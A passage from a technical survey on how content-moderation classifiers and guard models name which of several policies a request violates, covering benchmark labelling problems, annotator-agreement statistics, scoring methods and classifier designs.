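Dong and colleagues conclude that models catch the dominant violation in a request and miss rarer ones beside it. The gap between micro-F1 and macro-F1 shows that the models handle rare policies badly. For example, an F1 of 0.88 on the six most common policies and 0.20 on the six rarest would roughly produce Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores. But a model that failed on drug abuse even when it was the only violation would have the same gap. To show that the dominant violation causes models to miss the rare one, we'd need to compare how often a model names a rare policy when a request breaks only that policy and when the request also contains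 an insult.

They also contrast coverage with a "safety accuracy" that often exceeds 0.93, which they define as the share of safe items passed. The values published to four decimals can't be shares of the 420 safe items, but all of them are possible shares of the full 1,400. These values may instead be the accuracy of the safe-or-unsafe verdict on every item. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged whether an item was safe 95% of the time, while naming, on average, 81% of the policies that a violating item broke.

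### How far to trust the answer key

Dong and colleagues created items with several violations by having the language model Grok-3 merge short texts on related topics, and people reviewed a tenth of the results. The 81% therefore doesn't measure how often real users break several policies at once. By contrast, in the Facebook hate-speech data that Mazzoni and Failla used, fewer than 3% of sentences broke more than one policy.

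Models also assigned most of the reference labels. DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o labelled every text, and human experts decided only where all three disagreed. At least two of the models agreed on the label for 560 of the 980 violating items. All three were then tested against these labels, which gave them an advantage. That advantage can't fully explain their scores, because GLM-4.5 did just as well as DeepSeek and Claude without having helped label the texts.

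Some of the labels are questionable. One published example is a sentence claiming that white Americans breed and fight pit bulls to make money for drugs. The answer key labels it as violating the policies on race or nationality and drug abuse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all named only the first, which counts as a miss. But the drug policy covers text that encourages, glorifies or gives instructions for drug use or trafficking, and this sentence does none of those things, so the models' answers are arguably more accurate than the key. Another example is a sexually explicit joke about the Holocaust, which the key labels under religion and gender but not sexual content.

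GMP also mixes the two kinds of request. Its insult policy covers only insults that don't target protected traits, so a slur against a gay man should fall under sexual orientation alone. But the first example in the paper is a single comment of a few words, labelled with racism, sexism and insult. A model that applies the insult policy literally will miss a label in the answer key. Some of the missing coverage therefore probably comes from overlap between policies, while items merged from two texts are more likely to contain two distinct harms. Separate scores for the two groups would be much more informative than the average.

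A literal reading might also explain why coverage fell when Dong and colleagues switched on the models' step-by-step reasoning, from 86% to 63% for DeepSeek-v3.1 and from 85% to 79% for GLM-4.5. They guess that the models overthink a task that only requires following explicit rules, but reasoning models could equally be checking each definition more strictly and so departing from a loose answer key.

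### Why the second name goes missing

Even with a perfect answer key, the way language models write their answers makes it harder for them to name a second policy. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, examined the probabilities that Llama 3 models assign to each label as they write a list, in tasks such as naming the emotions in a tweet. The larger and further-trained models usually put nearly all the probability on one label and almost none on the others, including labels they wrote immediately afterwards. After writing the first label, they did the same with the second.

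Part of the reason is that a language model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 1. If the model gives the credentials policy 60% for the bank message, only 40% is left for fraud and everything else, even though both policies certainly apply. The probabilities therefore don't show how likely the second policy is to apply. On the tweets, the label with the second-highest probability at the first step was not the next label generated in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The probabilities also gave little sign of whether the model was about to stop. The second label was less accurate than the first.

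Ma and colleagues found that the share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of such examples in the prompt. An operator whose examples each show one policy is in effect telling the model to name only one. Adding better examples doesn't reliably fix this, though. When Dong and colleagues added two examples to their prompt, one of them with three labels, coverage fell for four of the six models they tried.

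Some models name too many policies instead of stopping early. GPT-5.2 did this in Feng and colleagues' test, as did most of the models in Cisneros-Velarde's test when they judged one policy at a time. An operator should check which error a classifier makes before trying to fix it.

To get around the one-at-a-time bias, *Koa-decision* (2026) has the model score all the candidate labels in a single step and trains it to spread the probability over every label that applies. The probabilities still add up to 1, so two policies that both clearly apply get about half each, and the cutoff has to allow for that. A classifier that scores each policy independently, like Iris Content Guard, avoids this problem because a high score for credentials doesn't lower the score for fraud.

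#### Training examples with one label

Independent scores help only if the training data don't teach the classifier to suppress the second name. Suppose an annotator labels the bank message "fraud" and moves on. The usual approach, which *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) calls "assume negative", is to treat every label the annotator didn't give as wrong. If the classifier gives credentials a probability of 0.9, the training penalty for that label is

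−ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.3.

If the annotator had also recorded credentials, the penalty would have been −ln(0.9), or about 0.1. Training therefore pushes the classifier away from a correct answer. Ignoring the unrecorded labels doesn't work either, because a classifier that never sees a negative example can get a perfect training score by naming every policy.

Ovalle and colleagues found a compromise for Iris Content Guard. Each harmful training example counts as a negative for at most one category, called a "far zero", which must be unrelated to any category the example violates. A phishing request labelled "fraud" might serve as a negative for nuclear weapons, while its scores for privacy and illegal activities don't affect training. Safe examples count as negatives for all 14 categories.

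Another approach is to infer the missing labels. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, started from training prompts with one label each and estimated the others from similar prompts. They used a smaller, fully labelled set to decide how many prompts should get each label. On one of their three test sets, these two steps raised mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right prompts for each category, from 0.44 to 0.48. Accounting for which labels tend to occur together raised it to 0.50. GPT-4o scored 0.30, but Kou and colleagues reduced its answers to yes or no for each category, which puts it at a disadvantage on a ranking measure.

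#### Rare policies

Labelling each example with only one policy hurts rare policies most. If 2% of the harmful examples carry a policy's label and the rest count as negatives, the classifier trains on 49 negatives for each positive, and some of those negatives are violations that an annotator labelled with a more prominent policy. To limit this, Ovalle and colleagues never gave a category more far zeros than positive examples.

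This explanation is weaker for the models in GMP, which read the policies in a prompt and had no training on the benchmark's labels. Dong and colleagues suggest that the companies' safety training favours common violations, but they didn't test this idea. Small samples also make the scores unreliable. With 34 drug-abuse items, a measured recall of 50% could be off by 17 points in either direction.

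### What a single answer hides

A test set with only one label per item distorts the score, much as training data labeled that way distorts the classifier. If a request breaks two policies, a classifier that correctly names both is marked wrong for the second, while a classifier that can name only one policy per request can get full marks.

Kou and colleagues had ten people choose every category that applied to each of 15,063 prompts and answers, and kept the labels that a majority chose. This produced 24,034 labels, about 1.6 per item. Keeping only one label per item would discard at least 37% of them. Doing the same with GMP would discard 49% of its labels.

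Some of those extra labels repeat a harm that another label already covers. Kou and colleagues list hateful or violent content, physical harm, and fraudulent or deceptive activity for a user who hates his neighbour and wants to harm him without getting caught. The first two labels both describe the wish to harm the neighbour. A benchmark would be fairer if it accepted either of those two than if it required both or a specific one.

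Requiring one answer can also change which cases a study includes. Mazzoni and Failla had to leave out only 175 sentences, but those are the ones for which naming the policy is hardest. Iris Content Guard can flag a request in several categories, but its test set assigns each item only one, so the published results can't show whether it finds a second violation.

Some systems find several violations but report only one. When the prompt includes examples, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* makes three calls to each open-weight model, one each for sexual, graphic and hostile content. The calls can return three different unsafe labels for the same post, but the system keeps only one, chosen by a fixed order of severity.

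### Which names to report

When a request violates several policies, the designer has to decide which of them the system should report. Large platforms have settled this differently for their public statistics. In its 2023 enforcement report, TikTok counted each removed video under every policy it violated. Under the method described in Meta's *Content actioned*, each action is attributed to one primary violation, usually of the most severe standard, and the reviewer chooses in other cases. YouTube also uses the most severe violation. If several are severe, its reviewers pick the one that is most obvious or most indicative of the uploader's intent.

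Suppose the four-policy list ranks credentials first, then fraud, harassment and personal data.

| What the system reports | Bank message | The two texts |
|---|---|---|
| All policies | credentials, fraud | credentials, fraud, harassment |
| Most severe policy | credentials | credentials |
| Primary and secondary, by rank | credentials, then fraud | credentials, then fraud |
| Primary and secondary, by separate harm | credentials | credentials, then harassment |

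**Reporting all policies** leaves out none of the violations. The user with the bank message learns that both the deception and the password are problems, so he is less likely to remove one and try again with the other. The drawback is that the totals for the separate policies add up to more than the number of requests. It is also the hardest option for the classifier, which has to get the whole set right.

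**Reporting the most severe policy** works for the bank message, where "credentials" describes the act well enough. It fails for the two texts because the reported policy doesn't reflect the threat. This method ranks whole policies, but severity depends on what the user is asking for. The harassment policy, for example, covers both rude texts to a coworker and threats of violence, and no single rank suits both.

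Reporting only the most severe violation also makes some classifier errors worse. If the classifier wrongly adds "credentials" to an ordinary fraud request, this method replaces the right name with the wrong one, while a system that reports every violation still includes the right name. YouTube's tie-breakers wouldn't necessarily settle the bank message either. The most obvious violation is the fake bank text, which suggests fraud, but the user's aim is to get the password, which suggests credentials.

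**Reporting a primary and a secondary policy** keeps the statistics simple, because analysts can count only the primary names, and it leaves room for a second response. But if the system fills both places by rank, it labels the two texts as credentials and fraud, which name the same act, and again leaves out the threat. It's better to reserve the second place for a separate harm. The bank message then gets one name, and the two texts get credentials and harassment. A person or a further step in the program has to decide whether the harms are separate, and if a request has three, one will still be left out.

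Whichever of these an operator prefers, the classifier should return every policy the request violates, and a fixed rule should choose which to report. The operator can then change the rule later, for example to rank threats above stolen passwords, and apply it to old records. If the classifier returned only the primary policy, someone would have to reread the requests.

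## Labelling examples and building a fair test

Scoring attribution requires an answer key that labels each example with the policies it breaks. In GMP, language models assigned most of those labels. Other tests rely on people, who also disagree, and the usual ways of reporting their agreement can make an unreliable answer key look reliable.

### Building a test from 41 policies

Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev and Laya on sentences from a dataset that Zheng, Liu and colleagues built with 28 graduate students in computer science (*HateModerate*, 2023). They started from Facebook's policies and assigned each one to one of seven students, who searched existing hate-speech datasets for at least 200 sentences that broke it.

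Searching for "filth" and "dirt" turned up enough examples for the policy against comparing people to filth. The student working on the policy about victims of hate crimes found almost nothing until colleagues suggested searching for "lynching" and "holocaust". The students found only three examples for the policy against advertising services that claim to change a person's sexual orientation. They filled such gaps by writing sentences themselves or generating them with GPT-3.

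Another 16 students then checked the results. Each checker saw a sentence together with the policy it supposedly broke and answered "match" or "no match". The team removed any sentence that received even one "no match", and repeated the process until every policy had at least 50 valid examples.

The checkers gave the same answer 89.64% of the time. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.521.

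### Why 90% agreement can be mediocre

Alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement. Dₑ is the rate we'd expect if we shuffled all the answers at random among the sentences. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Here Dₒ is 1 − 0.8964, or 0.104, so an alpha of 0.521 implies that Dₑ is about 0.216. If a fraction p of the answers is "no match", two answers drawn at random differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 0.216 when p is about 12%. Nearly nine in ten answers were therefore "match", presumably because another student had already chosen the sentence for that policy. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time.

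The same numbers give a more intuitive figure. When one checker rejected a sentence, a second checker would also have rejected it only about 58% of the time. (The published figures are averages, so these estimates are rough.)

Zheng and colleagues also had students check whether non-hateful sentences were related to a policy. Raw agreement was 91.15%, hardly higher than before, but alpha was 0.808. The students answered no about 36% of the time, and a second checker would have confirmed about 88% of those answers.

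Policies that are rarely violated are especially prone to this problem. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports raw agreement above 97% on whether tweets were scams and on whether they contained adult content. Average kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does, was 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams. Nearly all the agreement on scams came from tweets that obviously weren't scams.

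Long lists inflate raw agreement too. Suppose one person labels the bank message "credentials, fraud" and another labels it "fraud". With four policies, they agree on three of the four decisions, or 75%. With 41 policies they would agree on 40 of 41, or 98%, although they disagree about exactly the same thing. *Jaccard distance* avoids this by ignoring the policies that neither person named:

1 − (names both people gave) / (names either person gave).

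It is 1/2 for the bank message on both lists.

An average over the whole list can also hide poor agreement on rare policies. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, show that when alpha is based on the share of differing decisions, the list's alpha is a weighted average of the separate labels' alphas, apart from a small-sample adjustment. Each label has weight 2p(1 − p), where p is how often people apply it. A policy applied to 2% of requests therefore gets less than a tenth of the weight of one applied to 30%. They recommend publishing each label's frequency and agreement alongside the overall figure.

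HateModerate's final labels are probably more reliable than an alpha of 0.521 suggests, since the team removed every sentence that a checker rejected. This also removed many borderline cases. The checkers only confirmed or rejected a policy someone else had proposed. Nobody measured whether two people would pick the same policy when choosing freely from all 41, which is the task Mazzoni and Failla gave the models.

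### Agreement on harm and on the category

The headline agreement figures for two large safety datasets don't show whether people agree less on the category of harm than on whether there is harm. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 81.68% agreement on whether an exchange with a chatbot is safe, but this doesn't cover its 14 categories of harm. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports about 74% agreement without separating harm from category.

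*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports separate figures for a set of Arabic prompts. Two native speakers independently judged 500 prompts that already had a proposed category.

| Decision | Prompts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | 500 | 94.4% | 0.820 |
| Is the proposed category right? | 291 | 94.2% | 0.839 |
| Final label, one of 12 | 500 | 91.0% | 0.888 |

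The final label has the lowest raw agreement but the highest kappa. The two columns imply that chance alone would produce about 69% agreement on harmfulness but only 20% on the final label, which has twelve options. The higher kappa therefore doesn't mean people found it easier to name the category than to judge harm, and Abdelnasser and colleagues advise caution in comparing the kappas. The raw counts are easier to interpret. Of the 45 disagreements on the final label, 28 were about whether the prompt was harmful and 17 were about the category.

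Like the HateModerate checkers, these annotators were confirming a proposed label. They skipped the category question for 99 harmful prompts whose proposed category was "Other", since there was nothing specific to confirm. The measured agreement on categories therefore excludes the prompts that were hardest to categorise.

Kachwala and colleagues checked the labels in PluRule by letting people choose freely from a Reddit community's rules. Three of the researchers independently decided which rules applied in each of 100 cases. All three agreed on 85, two agreed on 12, and one researcher settled the remaining 3. The automatic labels matched the human ones in 96 cases, and all 4 mismatches were among the 12 cases where one person had dissented.

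That is high agreement for a free choice, but the researchers were reading the moderator's comment, which often cites the rule, rather than the comment that broke it. The check shows that the labels usually record what the moderator meant, but not whether another moderator would have cited the same rule.

The sample also excludes the hardest overlaps, because Kachwala and colleagues had already discarded the moderator comments that closely resembled more than one rule, which were about a fifth of the candidates. Human agreement and the models' scores would probably both be lower if the test included those cases.

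People also disagree about whether borderline requests are harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified and had people relabel them. Kappa on the yes-or-no label was 0.55, and that label changed for 27.5% of the prompts. The answer key for detection is therefore uncertain for such prompts too.

Asking about categories may help people judge harm. Ji and colleagues first had annotators decide whether an exchange was harmful in general, which caused serious disagreements between the annotators and the research team. When they replaced that question with 14 questions about specific harms, agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. They moved the ranking of answers into a separate stage at the same time, so the specific questions may not account for the whole increase.

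### A policy nobody checked

Suppose an operator inherits requests that reviewers labelled only for fraud and harassment, then adds the credentials policy to the list. Treating the missing credentials labels as "no" would penalise correct answers in a test, just as it does in training. The answer key should therefore mark each policy as broken, not broken or not checked.

In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) follow this rule when training a guard model on 377,930 records from many public datasets. If a dataset's creators never labelled a category, the training treats that category as unknown rather than absent. Hu and colleagues also record whether each label came directly from the original dataset, was converted from its other fields by an explicit rule, or was guessed from evidence such as keywords. They give guessed labels a quarter of the weight of other labels in training and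 never use them for testing.

When some labels are unknown, an operator can still calculate precision and recall for a policy from the requests that someone checked against it. Exact match requires a label for every policy, so the operator should calculate it only on requests that someone checked against all of them. The checked requests may not be typical, though. If reviewers stop at the first violation they notice, then on requests that break several policies they will rarely check for the less obvious violations.

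Both large policy tests have gaps in their labels. HateModerate's checkers compared each sentence only with the policy that someone had proposed for it, not with the other 40. A few hundred sentences ended up under several policies because different students happened to find them. Mazzoni and Failla removed sentences with more than one label, but others may break a second policy that nobody noticed, and a model that named that policy would be marked wrong. In PluRule, a comment counts as compliant if no moderator replied to it. Some of those comments may break a rule that no moderator enforced, so some of the models' apparent false alarms may be correct.

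### Compliant examples that resemble violations

A test also needs compliant requests, and the choice of those requests affects the result as much as the choice of violations. If they were all about recipes and holidays, a classifier that reacted to the words "bank" and "password" would do very well. Including the staff notice would reveal that the classifier relies on those words.

Each policy needs its own lookalikes, which are harmless requests that resemble violations. For the credentials policy, a user could ask how to reset his own password. For harassment, he could ask for help writing a blunt but civil complaint to a coworker, and for personal data, help removing his home address from a website. Without lookalikes for every policy, the test can't show which policies cause false alarms.

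Zheng and colleagues found lookalikes by ranking non-hateful sentences from an existing dataset by their average similarity to each policy's hateful sentences, then keeping the top 100 per policy. Similar wording didn't guarantee relevance, and the search returned "Some men are sexist" for a policy against comparing people to objects. Two students therefore checked each sentence, and one rejection was enough to remove it. A further check found that about 3.6% of the supposedly non-hateful sentences were actually hateful.

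A test full of harmless lookalikes will produce more false alarms than ordinary traffic does. To learn how many innocent users the classifier will block, an operator should measure false alarms separately on a random sample of real requests.

### Scoring a policy against everything else

Once the examples have labels, the evaluator has to decide which count as negatives for each policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model of that name, describes two methods. In *one-versus-all* scoring, every request that doesn't break the policy is a negative, including requests that break other policies. In *one-versus-benign* scoring, only requests that break no policy are negatives, and the evaluator leaves out those that break only other policies.

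In the invented confusion table for the four-policy list, the classifier named fraud for 35 of the 40 fraud requests, 14 requests that broke other policies, and 4 compliant ones. One-versus-all precision is therefore 35/(35 + 14 + 4), or 66%. One-versus-benign scoring leaves out the 14 requests that broke other policies, which raises precision to 35/39, or 90%.

| Policy | Right uses of the name | Wrong uses, other violations | Wrong uses, compliant requests | Precision, one-versus-all | Precision, one-versus-benign |
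|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 22 | 3 | 3 | 79% | 88% |
| Fraud | 35 | 14 | 4 | 66% | 90% |
| Harassment | 30 | 9 | 1 | 75% | 97% |
| Personal data | 27 | 10 | 2 | 69% | 93% |

Under one-versus-benign scoring, the 36 requests that the classifier flagged under the wrong policy no longer lower its precision. They still lower recall for the policy it should have named, but a classifier that can name several policies can avoid that too. A perfect detector that names all four policies whenever it finds a violation would have 100% precision and recall for every policy, even though it can't tell the policies apart. Under one-versus-all scoring, its precision would be 40/160, or 25%.

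Inan and colleagues used one-versus-all for their own model, Llama Guard. They used one-versus-benign for commercial moderation services tested on another organisation's categories, because they had no straightforward way to match each service's fixed categories to the test's. They warn that one-versus-benign can produce optimistic results, since it may remove the hardest negatives. The services' category scores therefore come from an easier test than Llama Guard's.

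Ghosh and colleagues used a different lenient method, grouping overlapping categories into broad themes and counting an answer as correct if it fell within the same theme as the reference label. That can be a sensible measure for an operator who responds the same way to everything in a theme, but it doesn't reveal confusion between categories within a theme.

One-versus-all does need labels for every policy, or some correct names will count as false positives.

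### Twelve examples per policy

Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark has 10 to 14 violating requests for each policy. Suppose a classifier correctly names a policy for 6 of 12. The *Wilson interval*, which Abdelnasser and colleagues use for their raw agreement figures, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of examples and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.5 and n = 12, the interval runs from 25% to 75%.

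| Correct names | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 24% |
| 6 of 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 200 of 400 | 50% | 45% to 55% |

A classifier that fails to name the violated policy in all 12 test examples might still name it for almost a quarter of violations in general. To halve the width of the interval around this estimate, an operator needs about four times as many examples.

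A large dataset can still have too few examples for some policies. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 labelled prompts, including 3,915 about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. They set aside a quarter of the data for testing, so the test set would contain about 22 self-harm prompts if each category were split proportionally.

### A procedure for a new list

For each of the four policies on the list, an operator could collect 100 requests that break only that policy and 100 compliant lookalikes, for a total of 800. Requests that break several policies should form a separate set with its own scores. Real requests are best, but policies that are rarely broken will probably need requests written or generated for the test. Rewrites of the same request aren't independent examples, so the confidence intervals should be wider if the test includes them.

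Two people should check each request against every policy without seeing the intended label or each other's answers. For four policies with 200 requests each, that means 6,400 decisions. For 41 policies with 200 requests each, it would mean 672,400, which few organisations could afford. With a long list of policies, the labellers could instead check each request against the policies it most plausibly breaks and mark the rest as unchecked. If a classifier later names an unchecked policy, two people should check the request against that policy too, without knowing which classifier named it.

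When labellers disagree about an example, a third person can settle it using the written policies and record the reason. These examples should stay in the test, because discarding them would make it easier and could change what it measures. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests chatbots for harms to disabled people, two raters agreed on 382 exchanges and judged 17.5% of them harmful. They disagreed on another 143, and an adjudicator judged 57 of those (40%) harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. If reasonable people still disagree after discussing a request, the operator can accept either answer or report the score on such requests separately.

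**Compute the trivial baselines.** On the 800-request test, they would be as follows.

| Program | Violations flagged | Named correctly | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "fraud" | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Detects perfectly, then picks a name at random | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |

A classifier with an exact match of 60% might therefore be unable to tell the policies apart. Baselines are just as useful for detection. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested a guard called FanarGuard on 120 exchanges and found it 84% accurate, but calling every exchange safe would have been 80% accurate. FanarGuard caught only 7 of the 24 unsafe exchanges.

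The operator should report detection and attribution separately. For detection, the operator needs the share of violations flagged and the share of compliant requests flagged. For attribution, the main figure is the share of violations matched to the correct policy, reported for each policy and overall, along with a confusion table. Every share should have an uncertainty interval and the number of examples it is based on.

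To compare two classifiers, the operator should run both on the same requests and count those that only one of them got right. If there are five or fewer such requests, the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level even if the same classifier got them all right, because a fair coin lands the same way five times in a row about 6% of the time. With 12 examples of a policy, one classifier would have to get at least six right that the other got wrong, even if the reverse never happened, before the operator could conclude from that test that it was better at naming the policy.

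## Choosing how the classifier reads the policy list

With a policy list and a test set ready, an operator still has to decide how the policies reach the classifier. That choice affects how long each answer takes, how much work a new policy causes and which errors are likely. (Researchers measured the latencies below on different hardware and inputs, so a tenfold difference means something and a twofold one may not.)

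### All policies in one prompt

The simplest design puts the whole policy list and the request in one prompt and has a language model name the policies the request violates. It takes one call, and changing a policy only requires editing text. The model can also compare neighbouring policies before it chooses, which seemed to help gpt-oss-120B in Cisneros-Velarde's test.

Putting every policy in the prompt takes a lot of computation when the list is long. When Hu and colleagues put the rules and categories for all 73 of their policies in one prompt, the inputs were 12,742 to 27,318 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Only 23 of 1,000 inputs fitted within their model's normal limit. After they raised the limit, each case took 725 milliseconds, and in 115 of 128 cases the model named a category outside the set that applied. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI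 Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, also warn that irrelevant policies in a prompt can lower accuracy.

The order of the policies can also change the classifier's answer. In *PolicyMem*, Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled a policy list without changing its wording. The top choice of a 3-billion-parameter model that read the whole list at once changed in 28.3% of unsafe cases. If a case violates only one policy, at least one of two different answers must be wrong.

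*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), an early remedy, is an 8-billion-parameter guard model for videos. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw on everything before it, so the encoding of a later policy depends on the earlier ones, and a policy's position may affect how much attention it gets. SafeWatch instead encodes the policies in parallel. The tokens of one policy can't draw on those of another, and every policy gets the same position in the prompt, as though each came first, so their order makes no difference.

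Chen and colleagues tested SafeWatch on policies that they had both shuffled and reworded. Its average accuracy fell from about 72% with the original policies to 64.7%, while GPT-4o's fell only from about 44% to 43.1%. If SafeWatch's design works as intended, the order of the policies can't explain its larger drop, which leaves the rewording. Fine-tuning may have tied SafeWatch to the phrasing it saw in training.

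Separate encoding also makes border clauses harder to apply. A clause like "if the user wants to publish private details, use Personal data" refers to a policy that the model has no access to while it encodes the clause. It can only connect the two when it writes the answer.

### One question per policy

An operator can instead ask about each policy in a separate call, which takes K calls per request for a list of K policies. The calls can run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait K times as long, but the operator still pays for all of them. The list is easy to maintain because adding a policy only adds a call and doesn't change the answers for the existing policies.

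The main weakness is that each policy checked adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier model of this type, CPL-NoViD, on comments from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network of volunteer-run forums. On Reddit, it had an F1 of 0.53 for telling acceptable comments from violations, compared with 0.86 for a model that chooses among the rules.

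Accumulated false alarms probably aren't the main cause of that result, although they would produce one like it. Communities in the Lemmy data had about six rules on average and those in the Reddit data about three, so the problem should have been worse on Lemmy, but CPL-NoViD scored 0.80 there. Its developers had also tested it only on whether a comment broke one rule chosen in advance, which is a different task from searching a list.

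### One verdict per policy in a single answer

A model can also judge every policy separately within one answer. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues built a guard that does this at the bank Capital One (*AdaGuard*, 2026). The prompt lists the policies, and the model writes "compliance" or "violation" for each one. Feng and colleagues' AdaGuard is a different system.

Requiring a verdict for every policy should help with requests that break several, because the model can't stop after the first violation. But a longer list makes the answer longer, and the model can skip a policy or misnumber one. The training penalises both mistakes.

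Operators can switch written reasoning on or off, or let the model decide for each policy. In the last mode, the model first rates how hard the policy is to apply to this input, then writes out its reasoning only if the rating is high. During training, Kazemi Rad and colleagues had the model judge the same policy again without reasoning, to teach it when reasoning helps. The reward was 1.5 if reasoning had turned a wrong verdict into a right one, and −1.25 if it had done the reverse.

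They tested several guards on policies from 20 categories that they had kept out of AdaGuard's training.

| Model | F1 on new policies | Average time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 s | 116 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning where needed | 88.2 | 7.5 s | 669 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2 | 11.6 s | 1,069 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 86.7 | 8.1 s | 199 |
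| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 77.7 | 63.0 s | 1,600 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.8 | 3.9 s | 121 |

(The times and token counts are averages over all the tests, including five older safety benchmarks.)

Reasoning raised AdaGuard's score by 1.6 points but made it about three to four times slower. More reasoning made OpenAI's model score much worse. Gemma 4 26B, a larger general-purpose model, scored slightly higher than any version of AdaGuard and took about half as long as the version that decides when to reason.

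None of these scores measures attribution, because a violation flagged under the wrong policy counts as correct. Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored each example as a whole because most of the other guards return one verdict for the whole list. The training examples had only five or six policies on average, so AdaGuard might do worse with a list of 41.

### Picking one rule

Samory and colleagues treat attribution as reading comprehension. Their model, ModQ, takes a comment as the question and the community's rules as the text that contains the answer. One version, ModQ-Extract, marks the start and end of a passage in the rules. If the passage runs across two rules, the program picks the rule that the passage covers most fully. The other version, ModQ-Select, scores the comment against each rule in a single batch and picks the rule with the highest score. Both use BERT, an older and much smaller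 kind of language model, and each trains in a few hours on one graphics processor.

A model like this could learn that rule 1 usually concerns civility and ignore the rule's text. To prevent that, Samory and colleagues shuffled and renumbered the rules while training ModQ-Extract. They also deleted one rule at random from each list, sometimes the correct answer.

On Lemmy, ModQ-Select's F1 ranged from 0.76 for formatting rules to 0.97 for rules against publishing private information. These figures overstate how well it names rules. Samory and colleagues grouped the rules into broad types to compare ModQ with older models, so an answer that names the wrong civility rule still counts as correct if the right rule also concerned civility. They also averaged the F1 for having a label with the F1 for not having it. Random guesses on Reddit score 0.49 on every type of rule by that measure.

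Scores were lower on the 20 communities or 20 rules held out from training, but ModQ still beat the older models on most types of rule. Its most common error was to pass a comment that broke a rule. It also confused formatting rules with content rules, which often overlap. For example, "tag all posts" counts as a formatting rule and "mark spoilers" as a content rule.

This design suits a forum where moderators cite one rule per removal, but it can't name two policies for the bank message. An operator could have ModQ-Select name every rule that scores above a cutoff, but each of its training examples has only one correct rule, so it has probably learned to give a second applicable rule a low score.

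### Scoring every label in one pass

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) scores each label without generating text. It uses a 0.3-billion-parameter *encoder*, a model that reads its whole input in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each position. The input lists the labels, each preceded by a marker, and then the text to judge. After one pass, the numbers at each marker reflect both the label and the text, and a small network turns them into a score from 0 to 1. The program returns every harm category that scores at least 0.5.

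GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds on a 64-token input, compared with 426 for an 8-billion-parameter guard that generates its answer as text. On a 1,024-token input, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. GLiGuard's average F1 for detecting harmful prompts was 87.7, and the best of the larger guards reached 89.4.

All of its published accuracy scores are for the yes-or-no question, and there is reason to doubt that it names categories equally well. GPT-4.1 gave each unsafe text in the training data one of 14 harm categories, and the training treats the other 13 as absent. If a text breaks two policies, the training therefore penalises a correct second name, which is the same "assume negative" problem.

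Another experiment, by Zaratiana and colleagues, gives indirect evidence. They compared flagging a prompt only when the model labelled it "unsafe" with also flagging it when the model assigned it any harm category. Adding the categories raised F1 by 4.3 points on a set of plainly unsafe prompts but lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation set. Some of the model's false alarms come from surface cues. For example, it labelled the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and a question about the least enjoyable part of family gatherings as hate.

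The labels are part of the input, so an operator can easily remove one and could in principle add one. But the published tests cover only the categories used in training. The encoder also reads all the labels together, so a new label could change the scores of the existing ones.

### A filter first, or a route down a tree

Most requests break no policy, so an operator can save money by running a cheap filter first and naming policies only for what it flags. *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, Hi-Guard, built for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A 2-billion-parameter model sorts posts into safe and risky. A 7-billion-parameter model then reads the risky posts along with the platform's rules and labels each violation with a four-level path, such as minors → inappropriate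 behaviour → delinquent atmosphere → underage drinking.

Training focuses on categories under the same heading, which are the easiest to confuse. At each level, a correct label earns 1 point and an unrelated one earns 0. A wrong label under the right heading costs 2^(l−1) points at level l. An answer that is right until the last level and then picks a neighbouring category therefore scores

(1 + 1 + 1 − 8) / 4 = −1.25,

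which is worse than a completely unrelated answer. An organisation that sends whole headings to the same team would want the opposite. Adding this penalty raised accuracy by about one point on familiar categories and by 0.3 points on new ones.

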